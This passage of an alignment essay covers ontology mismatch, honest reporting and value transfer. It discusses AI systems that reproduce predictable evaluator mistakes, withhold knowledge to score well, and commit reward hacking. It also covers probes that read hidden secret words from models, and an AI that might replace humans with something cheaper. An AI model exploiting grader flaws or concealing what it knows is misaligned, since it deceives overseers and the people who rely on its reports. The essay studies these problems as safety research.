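A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion when the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Suppose an officer takes a stench as proof of disease and so marks "miasma" as correct for every stinking yard, including those with clean wells. An AI that gets the best possible score must then reproduce the mistake, so every such AI is dishonest. Random errors needn't have this effect, because an AI that can't predict them may still score best by answering honestly.

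Both theorems are about feedback on behaviour, so they don't rule out rewarding an AI for what happens inside it. They also assume that the AI and the evaluator use the same variables, so the problem exists even without a mismatch. A mismatch probably makes it worse. For example, an officer who believes in miasma will reliably mark "there is no such thing" as wrong, and an AI can learn that kind of mistake.

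### What grading rewards

Scoring rules can also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

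They suggest telling the AI to answer only if its confidence is above some level *k*, and subtracting *k*/(1 − *k*) points for a wrong answer. An AI with confidence *c* then expects to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *k*/(1 − *k*),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *k*. The penalty is 1 point for *k* = 0.5 and 9 points for *k* = 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues were writing about factual guesses, but we can apply their rule to a question about miasma. Suppose the AI's model contains everything that is wrong with a house, and the AI gives a 70 per cent chance that the grader wants "yes". If wrong answers carry no penalty, "yes" has an expected score of 0.7. With a penalty of 1 the expected score is 0.4, but with a penalty of 9 it is −2, so the AI does better to abstain. The rule makes the AI more careful about guessing the grader's meaning but gives it no reason to mention the well.

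Human judgement doesn't necessarily reveal a mismatch. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. The table shows what five kinds of reward would probably favour if nothing else in training worked against them.

| What earns the reward | Replies it favours | How a mismatch can stay hidden |
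|---|---|---|
| Matching an approved "yes" or "no" | Nearest counterpart | The AI uses whatever map the grader expects |
| The same, with a large penalty for errors | No-referent answers in doubtful cases | The AI abstains and leaves out what it knows |
| Approval from human raters | Confident plain answers | Flags lose marks |
| Every flag, relevant or not | A standing notice | The important flag looks like all the others |
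| Good decisions by the listener | Flags that change a decision, and clear answers to plain questions | A false reason for closing the well earns as much as the true one |

The last rule looks the most promising, but developers can apply it only where they can tell whether a decision was good.

### Checking the reporter

Publishing a map in advance stops a reporter from choosing one to suit the answer, but people still have to check that the reporter uses it, which they could do by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. If a reporter says the house is free of miasma but predicts that the children will get worse unless someone closes the well, it has probably switched maps.

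This check can also penalize the wrong reporter. An AI that uses the nearest counterpart could reasonably answer both "There is miasma here" and "fresh air won't remove it", but these answers contradict each other in the officer's theory. A human simulator would pass easily, because it repeats beliefs that already fit together. The check works better on concrete predictions about wells and children than on what people believe about miasma.

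Consistency doesn't prove honesty either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that methods that compare a model's answers with one another can miss consistent, systematic errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites 2023 work in which a search for consistent patterns inside a network could find something other than the network's knowledge.

A more direct check is to read the AI's internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this. They copy activity from one model into a second, the oracle, and ask the oracle about that activity in English. The oracle learns from about a million examples, such as questions about the instructions the first model received.

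The researchers tested oracles on models that contained information missing from their outputs. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. On hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. When the researchers trained models on facts about invented people, oracles for open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent. The oracles often guessed wrongly without indicating any uncertainty.

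A reporter can fail a consistency check because its knowledge is fragile, even if it is hiding nothing. In the same experiment, the models that had learned the invented facts answered over 80 per cent of open questions about them correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers turned the questions into yes-or-no form.

Later work by Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to tell when to trust an oracle. The four oracles tested found the secret word between 17 and 65 per cent of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence was useless. In one case the rating was 100 per cent for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the top answer came back worked much better, giving 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

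All four oracles became more accurate, and in one case accuracy more than doubled, when the researchers made them choose from a list of 20 possible words. This helps an auditor who already has a good list. But if a concept is missing from the list, the oracle would have to name the nearest word on it instead.

Oracles are also trained to report, and they have their own faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that some oracles became worse at naming a concept that had been present throughout their training. In one setting, these oracles named the concept 35 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an oracle with ordinary training. The researchers could still find the concept inside the oracle, so the failure was in the reporting.

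Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model that detected reward hacking (an AI exploiting flaws in how people grade it) with 96 per cent accuracy, although its training included no examples of it. On familiar topics, another model scored 93.9 per cent, against 88.2 for a simple classifier that read its internal activity. These high scores come from tests where people had a name for what they were looking for and knew the right answer.

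An imperfect check can still discourage hiding. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received any information. Likewise, with *p* = 0.5 the clinic's AI hides every value below 0.41, but only those below about 0.28 if owners can find out half the time whether "healthy" applies. This assumes that the check is as likely to work on a case the AI wants to hide as on any other. The assumption is least likely to hold when a mismatch involves something people have no word for, because nobody could have included it in the training data for either the reporter or the oracle.

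## Whether values should follow a concept to its replacement

An officer may trust everything the AI reports about wells and air and still not know what to want. Suppose the town's charter promises every family a house free of miasma, and people have come to value this for its own sake. The AI's model has no concept of miasma. The promise might now cover contaminated wells, stinking yards, both or neither, and inspecting more houses won't settle which.

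*Value transfer* means carrying a goal or value over from an old concept to something in a new world model. An agent needs it in an *ontological crisis*, when its goals use terms that its new world model lacks. The term *ontological crisis* comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces its classical one, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

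One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors show, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world. Sensor readings are only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the readings. He tries instead to translate the goal into the new model.

### A corridor that grows by one cell

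Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. The utility function U gives a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀, so that the agent can value a new state by translating it back and applying U. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". The map is stochastic, so it may send a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the new state's utility is then the average:

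(U∘φ)(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s), summing over the old states s.

He chooses φ by checking how well each model could stand in for the other. φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts what an action will do, and a second map, ψ, translates that prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

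He measures each failure to match by its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

This is zero when q gives every outcome the same probability as p, and it grows when q gives low probabilities to things that p makes likely. If p is a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.03 bits when q gives heads a probability of 60 per cent, and 0.74 bits when q gives it 90 per cent. Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the two models' predictions after action x, and A₀ and A₁ for their predictions about the sensors. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

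Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program started with random mappings between the new cells and the old ones and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched new cells 1 and 2 almost perfectly to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4. It matched the new middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496.

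The first row of the table gives de Blanc's own result. The other rows apply his map to different goals.

| Goal in the old corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anywhere but the ends | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| Second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell from the right | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

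The goal "right end" transfers cleanly, and so does "anywhere but the ends", because old cells 2 and 3 are equally good and it doesn't matter which one the middle cell resembles. But if the goal is the second cell from the left, the middle cell gets a utility of 0.503.

The agent will treat that number like any other expected utility, as if the middle cell had an even chance of being the second one. But the agent already has full information about the corridor and its own position in it. The open question is whether the person who set the goal would count the middle cell.

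Suppose the agent is in the middle cell and can either stay or try a move that puts it in cell 2 with probability 0.7 and in cell 5 otherwise. It will try the move because 0.7 is more than 0.503, which is a mistake if the person would have been happy with the middle cell. If the move instead succeeds with probability 0.4, the agent will stay, which is a mistake if the middle cell is worthless to the person. Asking the person once would prevent both mistakes.

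Even the clean result depends on a choice. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell, so U could not distinguish them. In the new corridor, the right end is cell 5 and three steps from the left end is cell 4. De Blanc mentions cell 4 as a possible answer but finds it less plausible. Preferring cell 5 is right if the agent's charger is on the end wall, but wrong if the charger is three steps from a door at the left end. U doesn't record the reason for the goal, and φ can't supply it, because φ depends only on the structure of the two models.

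A simple check would catch the 0.503. Before acting, the agent could look at the old states to which φ sends a new state, and ask a person whether those states differ in utility. This applies Field's rule for ambiguous words to values. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, also recommends asking the programmers rather than optimising a probabilistic mixture of the possible matches. The check wouldn't catch the misplaced charger, because φ matches cell 5 to only one old state. To ask its programmers, the AI would also need a concept of "programmer" that survives the change of model.

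De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. A better search could make it faster but would still not reveal why anyone wanted to be in the second cell.

### Valuing what the old thing turned out to be

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that, by default, people who learn that X consists of Y should feel about Y as they felt about X. His example is people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, whether or not they are there to feel it, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of molecules. Yudkowsky thinks they should go on valuing warmth, since it was always the motion of molecules, rather than despair that the universe contains only particles and no warmth.

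Yudkowsky argues that values should follow a concept to its replacement, but he presents this as a norm, not a fact. It is a fact that hot water contains fast molecules, but whether heat is still worth having if it is made of something else is a value judgement. Someone who no longer cares about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who values molecular motion. A confused person therefore can't use consistency to choose between the two positions. Yudkowsky appeals instead to that person's intuition that it isn't especially sensible to end up caring about nothing.

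If he is right, telling people that a concept has no referent can also give them advice they don't notice. To people who love warmth, "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a report about physics, but it also suggests they should stop caring about warmth.

The default gives less guidance when a concept covers two different things. Suppose the same people had valued the heat of a fireplace and of a chili pepper as one kind of warmth. The fire speeds up molecules, while the chili triggers nerves that normally respond to heat. The people could decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or that chili never counted. The town's charter has the same problem, since people hated miasma both because it stank and because they thought it made them ill.

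A rule that always looked for a replacement would also produce silly results. Many scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone believed that caloric made warmth good. The nearest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but a person who loved warm summers has no reason to start valuing electricity. Yudkowsky would go back to the liking for warmth, which came before the false theory, and attach it to the moving molecules that make things warm.

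He treats divine command theory, on which "good" means whatever God wants, the same way. A believer who loses faith could despair, find the nearest thing to God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that came before the theory. All three are consistent, but he expects a confused person to find the last the most appealing. Returning to earlier feelings would also help the witch-hunting magistrate. He presumably hunted witches because he wanted to protect the villagers, and that wish is worth keeping.

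Going back has its own drawback, because some good principles grew out of false beliefs. Yudkowsky points out that the idea that God created all souls equal was important in turning people against slavery. Someone who discarded every principle with a mistake in its history might lose the belief in equality along with the theology. Keeping every explicit theory, however, may preserve a good deal of cruelty.

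He doesn't settle where to draw the line. One suggestion is to have someone look at what each rule would lead to and reject the one that horrifies them, but he notes that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little about a glorious death in battle.

### Robots, ghosts and depression

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai doubted in 2012 that losing faith was a severe one, because a world of gods, people and objects isn't very different from a world of people and objects. A world of particles, in which nothing basic corresponds to "me" or "other people", is much further from how we normally think.

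Dai imagined a household robot that collects loose change. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, its utility function no longer fits anything in the model, and so the robot crashes. He suggested that people avoid this by continuing to think in terms of people and objects, and consulting physics to solve particular problems. He thought this was rather clever, but doubted it would still work in a world where one person might have countless copies or many minds might merge. He also took seriously the possibility that some of our values have no acceptable translation.

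Some AIs with an untranslated goal would keep pursuing it rather than crash. Arbital describes one that has to make diamonds and can conceive only of universes built from indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal atomic nuclei, its best explanation is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the computer, and nobody knows what it would then do in our world.

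*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that keeping the old model is a poor solution for an AI meant to help people. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values depend on things in their own models of the world that they infer and never observe directly. An AI that plans with the human's model will predict badly, but the things people value may not be defined in the AI's own model.

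An AI can't simply aim for whatever people believe is good, either. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world lower when its pictures include mass graves, so the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news. But someone might sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and since there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what the AI should aim for.

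In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) imagines people who say they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they may no longer need to worry about the ghosts, but they still have to decide what to do with the values they justified by them. They might keep all these values without the explanation, drop them all, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. They may not trust their own first reaction, and Demski thinks an AI shouldn't take it as revealing their true values.

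A commenter replied that most of a person's motives don't depend on a belief in ghosts, so people would keep protecting their families. That is probably right about murder, but it is less clear about a costly funeral or a promise to a dead parent.

Demski also considers depression, which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another rather than a single underlying condition. An AI might track all of these problems and have no variable for depression. Demski doesn't want the AI to convince people that they are cured, or to use the best available translation when even that is bad. A more promising aim is for the AI to use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about better than their own models do. A patient can reasonably trust a brilliant psychiatrist's view of how depressed they are without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly,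 people could choose whom to trust with transferring their values to a new model instead of making every transfer themselves.

### Values without basic physical states

The crisis might come partly from how decision theorists write utility functions. De Blanc's U and the robot's utility function both assign a number to each complete state of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends attaching values to events instead, using axioms from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. An event can be anything the agent can think about, such as "the children are well", and doesn't have to be a set of physical states. Learning about particles then adds new events without removing the old ones.

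The main constraint is that values must average correctly. If A and B can't both happen,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the town gives "this house has no miasma" a value of 8, then learns that 90 per cent of the houses it calls free of miasma have clean wells and 10 per cent have contaminated ones. If the old value still stands, the value of a house with a clean well, *a*, and that of a house with a contaminated well, *b*, must satisfy 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 8. Both values could be 8, which would mean that the condition of the well makes no difference under the charter. But *a* could also be 8.8 and *b* 0.8, in which case a house with a contaminated well has only a tenth of the value the charter promised.

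So the approach prevents the crash but doesn't transfer the agent's values to the replacement concept. A later review of Demski's post accepts that the problem is real but objects more broadly that the axioms only hint at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to describe events and how it revises the values it assigns to them as it learns.

### Whether capable systems keep our concepts

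Some recent work suggests that crises of this kind will be rare. One participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, describing views held in 2025 and 2026, thinks an AI can become strategically capable most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them by finding more coherent explanations. That would make alignment much easier than the participant had believed a few years earlier. A commenter on Arbital's diamond example argued that the problem comes from writing goals by hand, and that an AI that had learned what "programmer" means could relearn it the same way under new physics.

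Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite possibility. If our concepts don't translate, an AI that really wanted to keep humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might willingly replace us with something that fits that version and uses fewer resources.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive into theories nobody has thought of yet. A town could in principle use them to write its charter's promises in terms that a later model is guaranteed to contain. But *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents still lacks precise examples for the various kinds of concept. Concepts like "soul" or "person" are likely to be among the harder ones.

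The guarantee also covers only information. It can ensure that a new model contains the temperature, but it doesn't establish that people should still value warmth. An AI that "corrects" a human concept decides which parts of it were mistakes, and if people value some of those parts, the correction also transfers their values to the new concept.

### How an answer can move a value

De Blanc's φ plays the same role as the reporter's correspondence map c. If the reporter uses c to answer, and the officer judges the answer by the old values U, the officer will act like someone with the utility function U∘c, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

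Suppose the charter scores miasma as −1 and its absence as 0. For the house with a fresh yard and a contaminated well, a map that follows the smell gives 0 and one that follows the illness gives −1. The choice of map therefore determines whether the town's promise covers wells. A developer may make that choice, or training may happen to favour one map without anyone choosing it.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) gives an example about an end rather than a means. An eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat asks you if animals have souls. You could explain that "soul" isn't quite what they care about and introduce theories of welfare and moral status, but they may walk away within thirty seconds. Or you could answer "yes" or "no" to what you think they meant, and go into more detail if they ask.

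"Yes" would probably mean that animals can suffer. But the altruist might have been thinking of the ability to reason, or of life after death. They might even believe that an animal without an afterlife deserves more kindness in this life, so "no" would give them a stronger reason to give up meat than "yes" would.

| Reply | Who makes the value transfer | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | The AI | The altruist never learns that suffering has replaced the soul |
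| "Not in your sense, but pigs can feel pain and fear." | The altruist, with the AI's help | The AI's choice of facts may favour one answer |
| "There are no souls." | The altruist, without help | They may conclude that cruelty doesn't matter |
| "Pigs can feel pain", if the altruist asks only that | Nobody yet | They may not ask, or may not see how it bears on souls |

The last row is narrow elicitation, which leaves the choice to the altruist's later self.

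In the first row, a mistake may never come to light, which is unusual for plain answers about miasma. If the officer only wants healthy children, a misleading "yes" is a mistake about means, and it will show when the children are still ill after a week with the windows open. But if the altruist avoids meat for life because the AI said "yes", nothing may ever show that the AI chose the wrong counterpart. So the danger of an unseen value transfer is greatest when people value the concept for its own sake. It disappears if every plausible counterpart has the same value to them, as old cells 2 and 3 do for an agent that only has to avoid the ends.

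The third row also has arguments on both sides. The altruist might needlessly abandon a concern for animals, and a town that hears "there is no miasma" might stop paying for drains. But the magistrate ought to abandon witch trials, and it may take a blunt answer to persuade him. How often people would drop too much is an empirical question that can't be settled with thought experiments about ghosts. An AI could lower the risk by also saying what the old value protected, for instance by telling the town that drains still prevent disease.

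### Reporting the facts and leaving the value open

An honest answer need not involve a value transfer, because the AI can report what it knows without first choosing a counterpart for the human concept. An example on Arbital is whether a diamond made with carbon-14 is diamond. The AI can report that these atoms form the same kinds of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon and have two extra neutrons, and let the owner decide whether they count as diamond.

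Chimpanzees are a harder case of the same kind. They show empathy and can plan, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than ours and no recursive language. Someone could agree with all of this and still not know whether to treat a chimpanzee as a person. If a reporter redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and then answered "yes" or "no", it would be making that decision for them.

A person can also know every relevant fact and still have no good way to transfer the value. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) imagines an AI whose programmer thought in Newtonian terms and believed that only people who exist now matter morally. Descendants of people from Earth are settling distant galaxies. In relativity, which distant events are happening "now" depends on how the observer is moving, and the difference is about

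v × d / c²,

where v is the observer's speed towards or away from the galaxy and d is its distance. At the equator, the Earth's rotation carries people along at about 465 metres per second. For a galaxy 100 million light years away and roughly above the equator, that alone moves "now" back and forth by about 310 years every day. People there could start to matter in the morning and stop in the evening.

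Using the AI's own frame of reference is probably closest to the programmer's rule, and it gives exactly that result. The AI could instead adopt one standard frame, or count only people whose births it could in principle have observed by now. It could also give up the rule and guess what the programmer would have wanted. Bayesian Investor finds all the options somewhat counterintuitive and doesn't claim that any is wrong. Even if an AI described the options and their consequences accurately, its user might still not know which to choose.

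These cases suggest that a flag can leave the choice to a person, but only if it describes the facts without picking the replacement. "By 'soul' I mean the capacity to suffer" is honest and clear, but it makes the choice for the altruist unless they object. The AI would do better to name two or three things "soul" might have stood for and say which of them pigs have. Even then, the AI decides which facts to mention, and an answer about chimpanzees that dwells on empathy will leave a different impression from one that dwells on the frontal cortex.

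Commenters on Jozdien's post objected that our own concepts of "moral status" and "suffering" may be as confused as the altruist's concept of "soul". If so, an AI with better concepts would be in the same position towards us as we are towards the altruist. It could tell us that our word "suffering" covers several different things, but we could hardly choose among them without words for their differences.
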